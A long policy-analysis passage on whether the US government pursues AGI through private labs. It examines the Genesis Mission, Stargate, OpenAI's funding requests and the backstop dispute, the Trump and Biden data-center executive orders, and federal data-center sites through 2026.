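On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), that called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported that members of the administration also likened the mission's scale to Apollo. The Manhattan Project comparison was natural for the Department of Energy, which runs the mission, because the department and its national laboratories partly descend from that project. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* notes that Kratsios provides general leadership while Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries out the work.

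The order never mentions AGI. Its stated purpose is to speed up the use of AI for scientific discovery, and its central product is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared computing system for researchers. The platform is meant to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services to the federal government's scientific data. It is also meant to include AI models trained for particular sciences, agents to explore designs and evaluate results, and robotic laboratories to run experiments.

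Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) gave the mission the broader goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The Genesis Mission would make sense even if AGI were impossible. A model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor doesn't need to write contracts or teach history. One phrase in the executive order does go further, promising "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and an AI that could do most of a scientist's work would be a long way toward AGI, whatever officials called it. But the order calls for many specialized models and does not require a single general system.

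On December 18, 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta. The others included chip designers, cloud companies, the consulting firm Accenture and the prize foundation XPRIZE, so the department was not choosing partners for their interest in AGI. Most of the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record an intention to cooperate and normally do not require anyone to spend money.

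The frontier labs supply models and engineers. Google DeepMind, for example, offered scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and research plans, and Anthropic offered its Claude models along with a team to build tools around them. The department supplies scientists with hard problems, decades of data, supercomputers and experimental equipment. (Its offer of land for private data centers is a separate program.)

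Whether Genesis helps the labs reach AGI depends largely on terms that Trump left to Wright. The order requires him to write policies on who owns and can sell the resulting inventions, along with standard agreements for using data and sharing models. If a lab may train its next general model on federal data from nuclear physics or materials science, it gets data it cannot easily buy elsewhere. If the data and the models trained on it have to stay on the platform, the lab gains a customer and some useful feedback.

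Funding so far has been modest. The department announced more than $320 million for AI in science in December 2025, and in 2026 it invited research teams to compete for another $293 million. The total, about $613 million, is some 2% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's dollars (over $30 billion). It excludes the supercomputers and staff that the laboratories already had, so it understates the effort, but hardly by enough to justify the comparison.

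### How the government got a bomb, a Moon landing and a vaccine

In each of three earlier federal programs to obtain a particular technology, private companies did much of the work.

The Army ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves to build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The government paid the full cost, about $2 billion at the time, and owned the plants, the nuclear material and the bombs. When a supplier was late, Groves could use the highest wartime priority rating, a power much like the one the Commission wanted for AGI.

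The public and nearly all of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project until August 1945, which is the best historical argument against reading much into official silence. But secrecy hid the project's purpose better than its activity. The Army took over hundreds of thousands of acres, and the project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. A secret AGI project on that scale would need so many chips and so much electricity that suppliers and utilities would notice, though a small one could stay hidden.

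In 1961, President Kennedy publicly set Apollo's goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade was out. NASA turned that goal into engineering requirements and chose the route, Congress provided about $25 billion, and companies such as North American Aviation and Grumman built spacecraft that NASA owned.

Operation Warp Speed is the closest parallel to delegated pursuit, because the companies developed the product themselves and kept it. In May 2020, officials announced a goal of 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The Food and Drug Administration then told manufacturers that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective. The government backed several companies using different methods, so that one failure would not end the effort, and it paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

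The contracts varied with what each company needed. Moderna received about $955 million for development as well as a purchase order. Pfizer paid for its own research and carried the scientific risk, but the government promised to buy the first 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each, if the vaccine won authorization. Vaccinations began in December 2020, ahead of the January deadline for the first doses.

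| Program | Target and who set it | Who pays | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A usable bomb, set by the government | Government | Government |
| Apollo | A Moon landing by 1970, set by the president | Government | Government |
| Warp Speed | 300 million effective doses, set by officials | Government and companies | Companies own the vaccines, government buys doses |
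| Commission's proposal | AGI, loosely defined and with no date | Government, through multiyear contracts | Not specified |
| SCSP memo | AGI for national security, with no test of success | Government, with loans and private capital | Government would have access, ownership unclear |
| Genesis Mission | At least 20 scientific challenges, set by officials | Government, with partners' contributions | Government runs the platform, labs keep their general models |

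Despite its name, the Commission's "Manhattan Project-like" program looks more like Operation Warp Speed, since it would mostly have paid companies to do what they were already doing. SCSP's proposed base near Washington is closer to the original Manhattan Project. The earlier programs were manageable because officials could tell whether the contractor had delivered, and neither proposal included a way to do that.

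An AGI program modeled on Operation Warp Speed could promise to buy $20 billion of services from the first lab whose system passed a published test, such as performing 80% of federal desk jobs as well as the current staff. A lab that gave itself a 10% chance of passing first would value that promise at about $2 billion. The government could also pay in advance for computing capacity at several labs that were trying different methods. Genesis includes neither measure, and its agreements do not require any lab to build a more general system.

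The lack of a purchase guarantee is weaker evidence than it seems. Vaccine makers risked spending heavily on a product that might fail or no longer be needed by the time it was ready, whereas AGI labs already had investors willing to bear their risk. The lack of a target is harder to explain, because setting one would require almost no money and would help officials judge the progress of the companies they were relying on. AGI is harder to define than an effective vaccine, but OpenAI and Microsoft wrote it into a contract, and officials could have borrowed a rough measure from the labs.

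## Stargate and the federal money that labs asked for

On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate, a new private company, at the White House alongside three executives. The company planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The government put no money into Stargate, although the White House setting made it look like a federal program.

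OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists four initial equity funders: the Japanese investment group SoftBank, OpenAI itself, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi's government was therefore the only one with an indirect stake in the project. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), SoftBank would raise part of the first $100 billion as debt from outside lenders.

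In the official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), two of the executives brought up AGI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Altman called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and spoke of the chance "for AGI to get built here", along with hundreds of thousands of jobs. Trump never used the term. When Altman finished, Trump asked him what AI would do for medical research and cancer.

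Trump promised to use "emergency declarations" to get the project built and to let the companies generate electricity at their own sites. When a reporter asked about Biden's order opening federal land to data centers, he said he would keep it. His reasons were jobs, investment and keeping the technology out of China's hands. He also invited Son and Altman to talk about AGI in front of the press, which counts against the view that the government was hiding an interest in it.

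The executives also said they could not have done it without Trump. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told him that the project would otherwise "simply be impossible", and moments later mentioned that the first data centers were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Son said SoftBank would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost. Son had promised $100 billion in December, Trump had asked for $200 billion, and Son returned with $500 billion. Executives standing next to a president have good reason to flatter him, so the construction schedule is better evidence of whether the project depended on Trump than their praise is.

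In July 2025 OpenAI said it had begun running early workloads at Abilene. By late October it had announced six sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin, with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity, most of it not yet built, and more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's head of global affairs sent the White House a long list of requests in March 2025, when officials were collecting ideas for the AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). The broadest requests were financial. OpenAI supported a sovereign wealth fund, government purchase commitments and guarantees, and "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" that would make lenders more willing to finance AI infrastructure. It also wanted relief from state laws, legal protection for training on copyrighted work, and faster approval of its products for government use.

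A second letter, Lehane (2025), followed on October 27 and focused on electricity. Lehane asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice the 51 gigawatts the country added in 2024, when China added 429. Lehane also asked the administration to work with Congress to widen a tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. The credit was 35%, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). It would have been worth $140 billion if all of Stargate's planned $400 billion had qualified.

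In May 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips and data centers on which the government could run frontier models. The letter compared the proposed supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI.

The table gives the fate of the main requests. "Open" means that officials had neither granted nor refused the request by the date shown.

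| Request | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faster security approval for AI products sold to agencies | Granted | Lehane's October letter praises a new, quicker process |
| Faster permits and access to federal land | Partly granted | The Action Plan adopted both, but putting them into practice took longer |
| Relief from state laws on frontier models | Partly granted | A December 2025 order challenged state laws, but Lehane's March letter concedes that overriding them takes an act of Congress |
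| Standard rules for connecting large power users to the grid | Partly granted | Lehane's October letter welcomes an Energy Department proposal to regulators |
| Keep the three-tier rule on chip exports, without caps on each country | Partly granted | The Commerce Department dropped the whole rule in May 2025, tiers and caps alike |
| Secure computing for national security work | Partly granted | Lehane's 2026 letter cites the $9 billion but asks for a longer commitment |
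| Protection for training on copyrighted work | Open, July 2025 | The Action Plan does not address copyright |
| The chip tax credit for data centers | Open, November 2025 | Bloomberg Government describes a request that would need Congress |
| Federal guarantees for AI infrastructure debt | Refused | Officials ruled out a backstop in November 2025 |

It is harder to establish what became of some smaller requests, such as a reserve of copper and rare earths, or priority orders for the turbines and transformers that data centers need. But OpenAI clearly did best when it asked for lighter rules or wanted to sell to the government, and worst when it wanted Washington to share the financial risk. This is what one would expect from a government that liked the industry but saw no need to fund it.

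OpenAI's letters also came to mention AGI less. In its March 2025 letter, OpenAI opened by saying that American AI was approaching AGI, and promised that AGI would bring more freedom and prosperity. Officials were free to reuse any of the text without attribution, but they left AGI out of the Action Plan. In the October letter, the term appeared only in statements of OpenAI's mission, and it did not appear at all in the letter to Congress. OpenAI's lobbyists seem to have decided that electricity, jobs and security were more persuasive. But much of the industry was dropping the term in those months, so the change may be weak evidence about Washington.

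### The backstop dispute

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could support the company's investments. KION quoted her as saying a guarantee would "drop the cost of the financing" and "increase the loan-to-value", the share of a project its owner can pay for with debt.

Suppose a hypothetical data center costs $10 billion and lenders will cover 60% of it at 9% interest. With a federal guarantee, they might cover 80% at 5%. The owner's contribution would fall from $4 billion to $2 billion, and the yearly interest would fall from $540 million to $400 million even though the loan is larger. The original $4 billion could then cover the owner's share of two data centers. If neither earned any revenue, taxpayers could owe the lenders up to $16 billion.

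Friar retracted the remark the same day. In a LinkedIn post reproduced by Tom's Hardware, she wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She explained that she had meant industrial capacity requires both the private sector and the government to play their part. Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories.

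These corrections are hard to reconcile with the March 2025 letter, in which OpenAI asked for guarantees and loans under the heading of infrastructure, after a sentence about how much capital data centers need. OpenAI could reply that it was endorsing ideas the administration had already suggested, that they were meant for the whole industry, and that some of the guarantees were promises to buy computing power. Even so, it had asked for federal help with the cost of borrowing, which is most of what people mean by a backstop.

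Sacks answered on November 6 that "there will be no federal bailout for AI," in a post quoted by The Blaze. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier. Tangermann, in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*, thought the announcement had unsettled investors further. A day later, unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

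The refusal is evidence on the priority test because officials chose to protect taxpayers over giving AGI-seeking firms cheaper financing. But the choice was easy while private lenders were still funding the firms. Sacks's reasoning is also compatible with delegated pursuit, because a government that wanted AGI would not need every lab to survive, just as Operation Warp Speed did not need every vaccine to work. His argument covers the failure of one company, not a credit crisis that hits all five at once.

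Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted that the refusal would last. She wrote to Sacks and Kratsios that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it took in (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected OpenAI of tying itself to the government and the wider economy so closely that officials would have to rescue it. Her letter overstates what OpenAI requested. She accused the company of seeking loan guarantees and grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centers, but the October proposal was about manufacturers of goods such as transformers and copper.

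Her larger worry is reasonable, because governments routinely rule out bailouts before a crisis and then provide them. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argued that OpenAI is unlike the banks because failure is normal in Silicon Valley and no technology company is too big to fail. He may be right about OpenAI's products, which customers could replace, but his argument is weaker for the debt if banks, insurers and pension funds hold it. A rescue on those grounds, however, would aim to protect financial stability and would be almost no evidence of whether officials wanted AGI.

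### Loans, guarantees and shares

No frontier lab appears to have received a federal loan, loan guarantee or equity investment by October 2026, but their suppliers did. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. That November the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Both deals help AI, but Intel makes chips for all kinds of computers, and any large buyer of power could have used the reactor's output.

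Federal ownership of shares in the labs became a real possibility in 2026. The press was discussing it by June (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). In July Altman was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. PYMNTS (2026) reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* that Anthropic had held no talks with the White House about a stake.

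Trump told TIME on September 28 that he would not nationalize the labs (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). When the interviewers asked why the government had not taken shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Speaking like an investor, he then said that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, and mentioned its cut of some Nvidia chip sales. A 5% holding would give taxpayers a share of the profits but normally very little say over what a lab trains. It would also give the government a financial reason to keep the lab alive, the entanglement Warren had warned about.

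### Who pays and who chooses the goal

Private money is far larger than direct federal support. The October 2025 plans for Stargate come to about $133 billion a year. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a national commission had urged the government to spend $32 billion on nondefense AI research by fiscal 2026, and that actual spending was about a tenth of that. One lab's building plans were some 40 times the civilian research budget for AI. Adding the $9 billion for the spy agencies to the federal total, as if it were all spent in one year, still leaves a ratio of about 11 to 1.

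This comparison is between a plan and actual spending, and it leaves out tax breaks. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which could be worth a great deal to data center owners. But a supermarket chain buying freezers gets the same deduction, so the tax break doesn't show a federal preference for AI labs, let alone for AGI.

If the labs would have built without federal help, that help mostly changed how fast and where they built. Trump described it this way at the Stargate announcement, when he said the money would normally have gone to China or other countries. OpenAI had adopted its goal of building AGI years before, investors had agreed to fund it, and construction was under way in Abilene before he took office. The labs, the supposed agents of a federal strategy, came to the government with their own goal and funding and a list of requests.

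That weakens but does not refute the claim that the state is the principal. A government can reasonably pay for speed alone. Pfizer was already developing its vaccine when officials at Operation Warp Speed promised to buy it, and they clearly wanted one. Location can matter as much, because a government might care a lot that AGI is built in Texas rather than Shenzhen. But Operation Warp Speed had a public target and a deadline, whereas Trump made the same argument about location for nearly $3 trillion of investments, many of them unrelated to AI.

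A better objection is that money is a poor measure of the government's influence. In its own letters, OpenAI treats electricity and permits as the main obstacles, and a permit that costs the government almost nothing can determine whether a $40 billion campus opens in two years or in six. Trump understood this leverage. At the same press conference, he suggested that whoever bought TikTok should give half of it to the United States in return for permission to operate, since the company was worthless without that permission. Yet he offered Stargate emergency help with its power supply that afternoon without asking for a share of the company or any say in what it would build.

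## Faster permits, power and federal land for data centers

Six months after promising Stargate emergency help with its power supply, Trump offered help to the whole data center industry by signing Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* gives the order's purpose as extending the American lead in "critical manufacturing processes and technologies" that matter for security, prosperity and science. The text does not use the words "frontier" or "AGI".

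### What Order 14318 offers

The order covers any facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, about as much as 80,000 American homes use. The power can go to training models, running finished ones for customers (inference), simulation or generating synthetic data. It also covers "components", which include transmission lines, gas pipelines, power plants, chip factories and networking equipment.

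A data center or component project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

A data center must exceed 100 megawatts to fall under the order, so every data center it covers qualifies automatically. The other three ways to qualify matter only for components. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the imaginary Airfield Act, and many cloud companies with no interest in AGI can meet it.

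The order's list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other sources that can run on demand, but not wind or solar. Data centers need steady power, but a government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably welcome electricity from any source, including solar farms with batteries. The list looks more like the administration's general energy policy than an AGI strategy.

The July order directed the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. It therefore allowed the kind of guarantee that officials refused to give OpenAI in November.

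The order also narrowed environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must study the effects of a major federal action before they take it, unless it belongs to a class of actions that normally does little harm (a categorical exclusion). The order gave agencies 10 days to list existing exclusions that could speed up data centers, and told the White House environmental council to coordinate new ones. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost is also presumed not to give the government substantial control. A $9 billion federal loan for a hypothetical $20 billion campus would therefore not normally trigger a review by itself. This presumption concerns environmental law, but it fits a wider pattern of the federal government supporting projects without controlling them.

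Another provision uses FAST-41, a 2015 law that created a federal Permitting Council to coordinate reviews of large projects. Once an agency identifies a qualifying data center, the council's director has 30 days to list it as a "transparency project" and can publish its schedule. The director can then upgrade it to a "covered project", which entitles the sponsor to a full timetable that the agencies manage together. FAST-41 makes delays visible and assigns someone to deal with them, but it does not guarantee approval.

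Other agencies had narrower tasks. The Environmental Protection Agency was to revise its air, water and toxic-waste rules and find polluted sites that developers could reuse. Wildlife officials were to assess ten years of common construction work in a single consultation instead of project by project. The Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates building in streams and wetlands, was to consider a standard nationwide permit for data centers. The Interior and Energy departments were to offer federal land, and the Pentagon could lease land on its bases.

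None of this depends on what a company trains or how capable its models are.

### What Biden's order had asked for

Trump's order revoked Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office. Trump had said at the Stargate launch that he would keep it. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), is much more explicit about frontier AI than Trump's. It aims to ensure that "future frontier AI can, and will, continue to be built here", and it defines a "frontier AI data center" as one where a company could, within a reasonable time, develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art.

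The Defense and Energy departments were each to look for at least three sites for such centers. Applicants would describe the frontier training they planned, and officials would weigh the quality of those plans and the skill of the applicants' AI scientists. Winners would have to accept whichever of a long list of lease terms the two departments judged to be in the public interest.

| | Biden's Order 14141 | Trump's Order 14318 |
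|---|---|---|
| Who can benefit | Builders of frontier AI data centers on federal land | Builders of any AI data center above 100 megawatts, and their suppliers, on any land |
| Training plans | Applicants must describe them | No requirement |
| Security | Standards for protecting sites, equipment and model weights | No standards for labs or models |
| Model testing | Agreement with the federal AI Safety Institute to evaluate models | No requirement |
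| Government use of models | Access for national security at market terms or better | No requirement |
| Electricity | Enough new clean power, matched to use hour by hour | Favors plants that can run on demand |
| Costs | Companies pay all of them, including market rent | Loans, guarantees and grants are possible |
| Deadline | Full operation by the end of 2027 | None |

Model weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model. A government that had entrusted AGI to private labs would have a strong reason to protect them. Trump dropped Biden's requirement that labs building on federal land secure their weights, along with Biden's other terms. Officials could still protect the weights in other ways, and most frontier training takes place on private land, where Biden's terms would not have applied. But the administration gave up an easy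 source of leverage over the labs and did not replace it in the new order.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Federal Action to Fuel Data Center Boom* (2025) described the revoked terms as "diversity, equity, inclusion and climate-related requirements" and did not mention the security and testing terms. If officials saw Biden's order the same way, they may have discarded the security terms without much thought.

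Biden's order resembles the amended Airfield Act in its training plans, regular assessments and government access. It passes the selection test and, at least on paper, the control test. But the best model of the day is a "frontier" model however far it is from AGI, so the order would have made sense even if AGI were impossible. The government also wanted to inspect the models partly because it was worried about them.

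Biden's order does worse on the priority test because its other aims could hold up frontier AI projects. A company could not run a frontier data center on federal land until it had secured enough new clean power, even if a gas plant was available sooner. Officials would also consider labor standards and the effect on competition, and would normally reserve at least one award for a group of smaller companies if they received a good enough proposal. Trump later removed most of these obstacles, but he also removed the link between federal land and frontier AI.

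### Power

The Energy Department's Speed to Power initiative is meant to get more electricity through the grid sooner. According to the Wilson Center, its main funding offer is about $1.9 billion for work such as reconductoring, which is replacing the wires on existing towers so that a line can carry more current. Reconductoring is faster than building a new line because the land and most of the permits are already in place. The new capacity can serve homes and factories as well as data centers.

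In 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that oversees interstate transmission, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. This may matter more to the labs than any subsidy, since a finished data center is useless until the grid operator agrees to connect it. But the order covers large users of every kind, and it does not apply to the separate grid that serves most of Texas, including OpenAI's Abilene campus.

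The administration has also kept old power plants open. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a plant to run during an emergency, usually for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025, Wright used this authority to stop a coal plant in Michigan and two oil and gas units in Pennsylvania from retiring, and he renewed both orders in August and November. An April 2025 executive order on grid reliability had attributed rising electricity demand to AI data centers and new factories.

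These emergency orders are a rare case where officials overrode a company's plans and made others pay, since electricity customers across the region fund the Michigan plant's continued operation. This resembles the sacrifice that the priority test requires, but the administration had other reasons to save coal plants, and the power goes to everyone on the grid. An order from Wright directing the electricity to a lab would have been better evidence for an AGI strategy.

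### From 16 sites to two main projects

In April 2025, the Energy Department named 16 of its properties as possible data center sites. The day after Trump signed his order, it picked four for the first round: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that the department might choose developers by the end of the year, but the selection took longer.

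The Department of Energy asked for offers to develop Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, in November 2025 and announced the winners the following July. The investment company Brookfield will develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the power company NextEra will build two gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected completion date. It names no tenant, and Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said in the same announcement that he had "personally advocated with the Secretary" for the project, which he expected to bring jobs, energy security and lasting economic growth. Members of Congress have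 long lobbied for federal projects in their states, and these benefits can explain Barr's support without AGI.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum for lease negotiations at Savannah River. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported that the plan includes two gigawatts of on-site generation. The Wilson Center cautioned in August that Amentum still needed a final lease, permits, and safety and security reviews.

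In October 2025 the Department of Energy was promoting two data-center sites at Oak Ridge, once part of the Manhattan Project. By August 2026 it was not accepting the proposals it had requested and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

The armed forces have offered land too. In October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia, and the Army sought developers for some of its land. Trump's order says leases on bases should support the Pentagon's "energy, workforce, and mission needs". A data center could meet that condition by giving a base backup power, regardless of what the data center computes.

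### The Ohio campus

The largest project on the department's land is planned for the Portsmouth plant in Pike County, Ohio, which also used to enrich uranium. The site was on the original list of 16, as CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* noted, but not among the four that the department chose in July 2025. In March 2026, the Energy and Commerce departments announced a partnership with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy would build a 10-gigawatt data center complex at Portsmouth, now called the PORTS Technology Campus, and 10 gigawatts of new generation.

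Most of the money for the power plants was supposed to come from Japan. In a trade agreement with Trump, Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and $33.3 billion of this would pay for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation at Portsmouth. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the deal a "direct result" of Trump's trade policies and said it was helping to reindustrialize the country. Portsmouth may have overtaken sites the department had picked earlier more because of trade policy than AI policy.

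A frontier lab is leasing most of the campus. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease for about eight gigawatts of computing capacity there. It said it needed the capacity for "frontier training" and for its products, and it repeated its mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

Federal officials seem to have expected this kind of use before OpenAI signed. In June, two months earlier, the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) described the project as a "frontier training AI data center". SoftBank was also OpenAI's main partner in Stargate, so officials were probably not surprised when OpenAI became the tenant. This description is the best evidence for delegated pursuit among the infrastructure measures, because it shows that at least one agency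 knew it was speeding up a site for frontier training. But the same announcement mentions fusion, quantum computing and national defense as possible uses, and the council's director, Emily Domenech, gave the goal as "American dominance in artificial intelligence".

A government mainly interested in reaching AGI might also have chosen a different developer. SB Energy's data center revenue was only $2.0 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, a newsletter article based on the company's financial filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Biden's order would have made experience with comparable projects a criterion. SB Energy did have a wealthy Japanese parent at a time when the administration was trying to turn Japanese promises into actual construction.

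OpenAI says the project will use both private and federal land, but it isn't clear how much of OpenAI's capacity will be on federal land. SB Energy's permit applications identify a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that the first buildings might go there because the cleanup of the old plant is still under way. If the first buildings are on private land, the government's early contribution will be mostly faster permits and help with power.

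The power is uncertain as well. Cape Fear Advisors reported that satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared ground near the first two buildings but no foundations. The existing grid can supply most of the first 800 megawatts, which is about a tenth of what OpenAI has leased. Nearly all the rest depends on new gas plants, which had no financing in November. Under the plan, a company owned jointly by the Commerce Department and a Japanese state bank would hold the plants, giving the United States a stake in OpenAI's power supply but not in its models. But SB Energy said in a filing that it had no agreement with any government, binding or otherwise, about paying for, building or owning the plants.

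Local government is also offering help. A draft agreement that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years, in exchange for payments of $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17.

Private companies are taking on the financial risk that the federal government refused in 2025. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the campus, has guaranteed up to $105 billion in case the tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying. The guarantee is much like the backstop that OpenAI's finance chief had described, except that a supplier provides it instead of the government.

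### Who benefits

The other data center known to have FAST-41 coverage, and the first to get it, is QTS's expansion near Richmond, Virginia. QTS builds data centers and rents out space in them. Its chief operations officer told the Permitting Council that data infrastructure was "vital to America's competitiveness and national security", an argument that any large data center operator could make.

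| Project | Developer | Tenant | Federal help | Status in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond, Virginia | QTS | None named | FAST-41 | Reviews due to finish in June 2027 |
| PORTS, Ohio | SB Energy | OpenAI | Land, FAST-41 | Cleared ground, no foundations in early November |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | None named | Land | Developers announced in July, completion due in 2031 |
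| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | None named | Land | Lease under negotiation |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Offer of land | Department not accepting proposals in August |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None named | None named | Offer of land | On the July 2025 shortlist |

Four projects have a developer. None of the developers is a frontier lab, and only one of those projects has a lab as its named tenant. By number of projects, the program favors companies that build and rent out data centers in general.

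Measured in gigawatts rather than number of projects, the result is nearly the opposite. The Ohio campus is more than five times the size of the one at Paducah, and OpenAI has leased most of it. Frontier labs may also become tenants at the other sites, because few other customers can fill a gigawatt or two. The number of projects is the better guide to whom officials chose, because gigawatts mostly reflect who is buying. Officials chose landlords, and a frontier lab became the biggest customer. That would be likely under either delegated pursuit or indifference, so the selection test does little to distinguish between them here.

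The leases would be more informative. Biden's order would have required applicants to include a plan for frontier training. The announcements for Ohio and Kentucky mention no such condition, and OpenAI's commitment to frontier training at PORTS is a statement of its own plans. Nothing OpenAI or the government has announced would prevent the company from stopping the training of new models in 2029 and using the whole campus to serve ChatGPT.

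### What has been built so far

The Wilson Center found that agencies' most visible progress on infrastructure was in permitting and choosing federal sites. But as of August 27, 2026, it could not find any completed data center, delivered megawatt or measurable cut in permitting or connection times that was due to the Action Plan. It blamed this more on how hard it has become to build anything in America than on the administration.

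Domenech is more optimistic. She said that reviewing a data center, its power plant and its transmission line in parallel cut the time per project by 25%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*. The saving is plausible, but for data centers it is still mostly a forecast. The Federal Permitting Dashboard lists June 11, 2027 as the estimated date for QTS to complete its reviews, and lists none of the four as complete.

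Slow delivery is only weak evidence of what officials wanted, since governments often fail to build things they very much want. The dates officials accepted are better evidence. Biden's order set a target of full operation by the end of 2027. Trump's order has no deadline, and officials celebrated a campus in Kentucky that will not be complete until 2031. They would probably have been less pleased if they had thought that AGI was a few years away and that the country had to get there first. But most of the labs' capacity is on private land, and officials may have seen the federal sites as a supplement.

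### Who pays for the electricity

Both presidents sought lower electricity bills for consumers. Biden's order required companies to pay for the transmission lines their data centers needed and asked applicants how they would avoid raising other customers' bills. Trump dropped the order but revived the idea in 2026 with his Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies promise to pay for the extra power infrastructure. At Portsmouth, SB Energy agreed to spend $4.2 billion on transmission with AEP Ohio. At Paducah, NextEra plans to generate more power than the campus needs and sell the rest to the regional grid.

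The pledge addresses the risk that utility customers will pay for power lines built for data centers. If a utility with a million customers spends $1 billion on new lines for one data center and divides the cost equally, each customer eventually pays $1,000. Voters had noticed this risk, and Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reported that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

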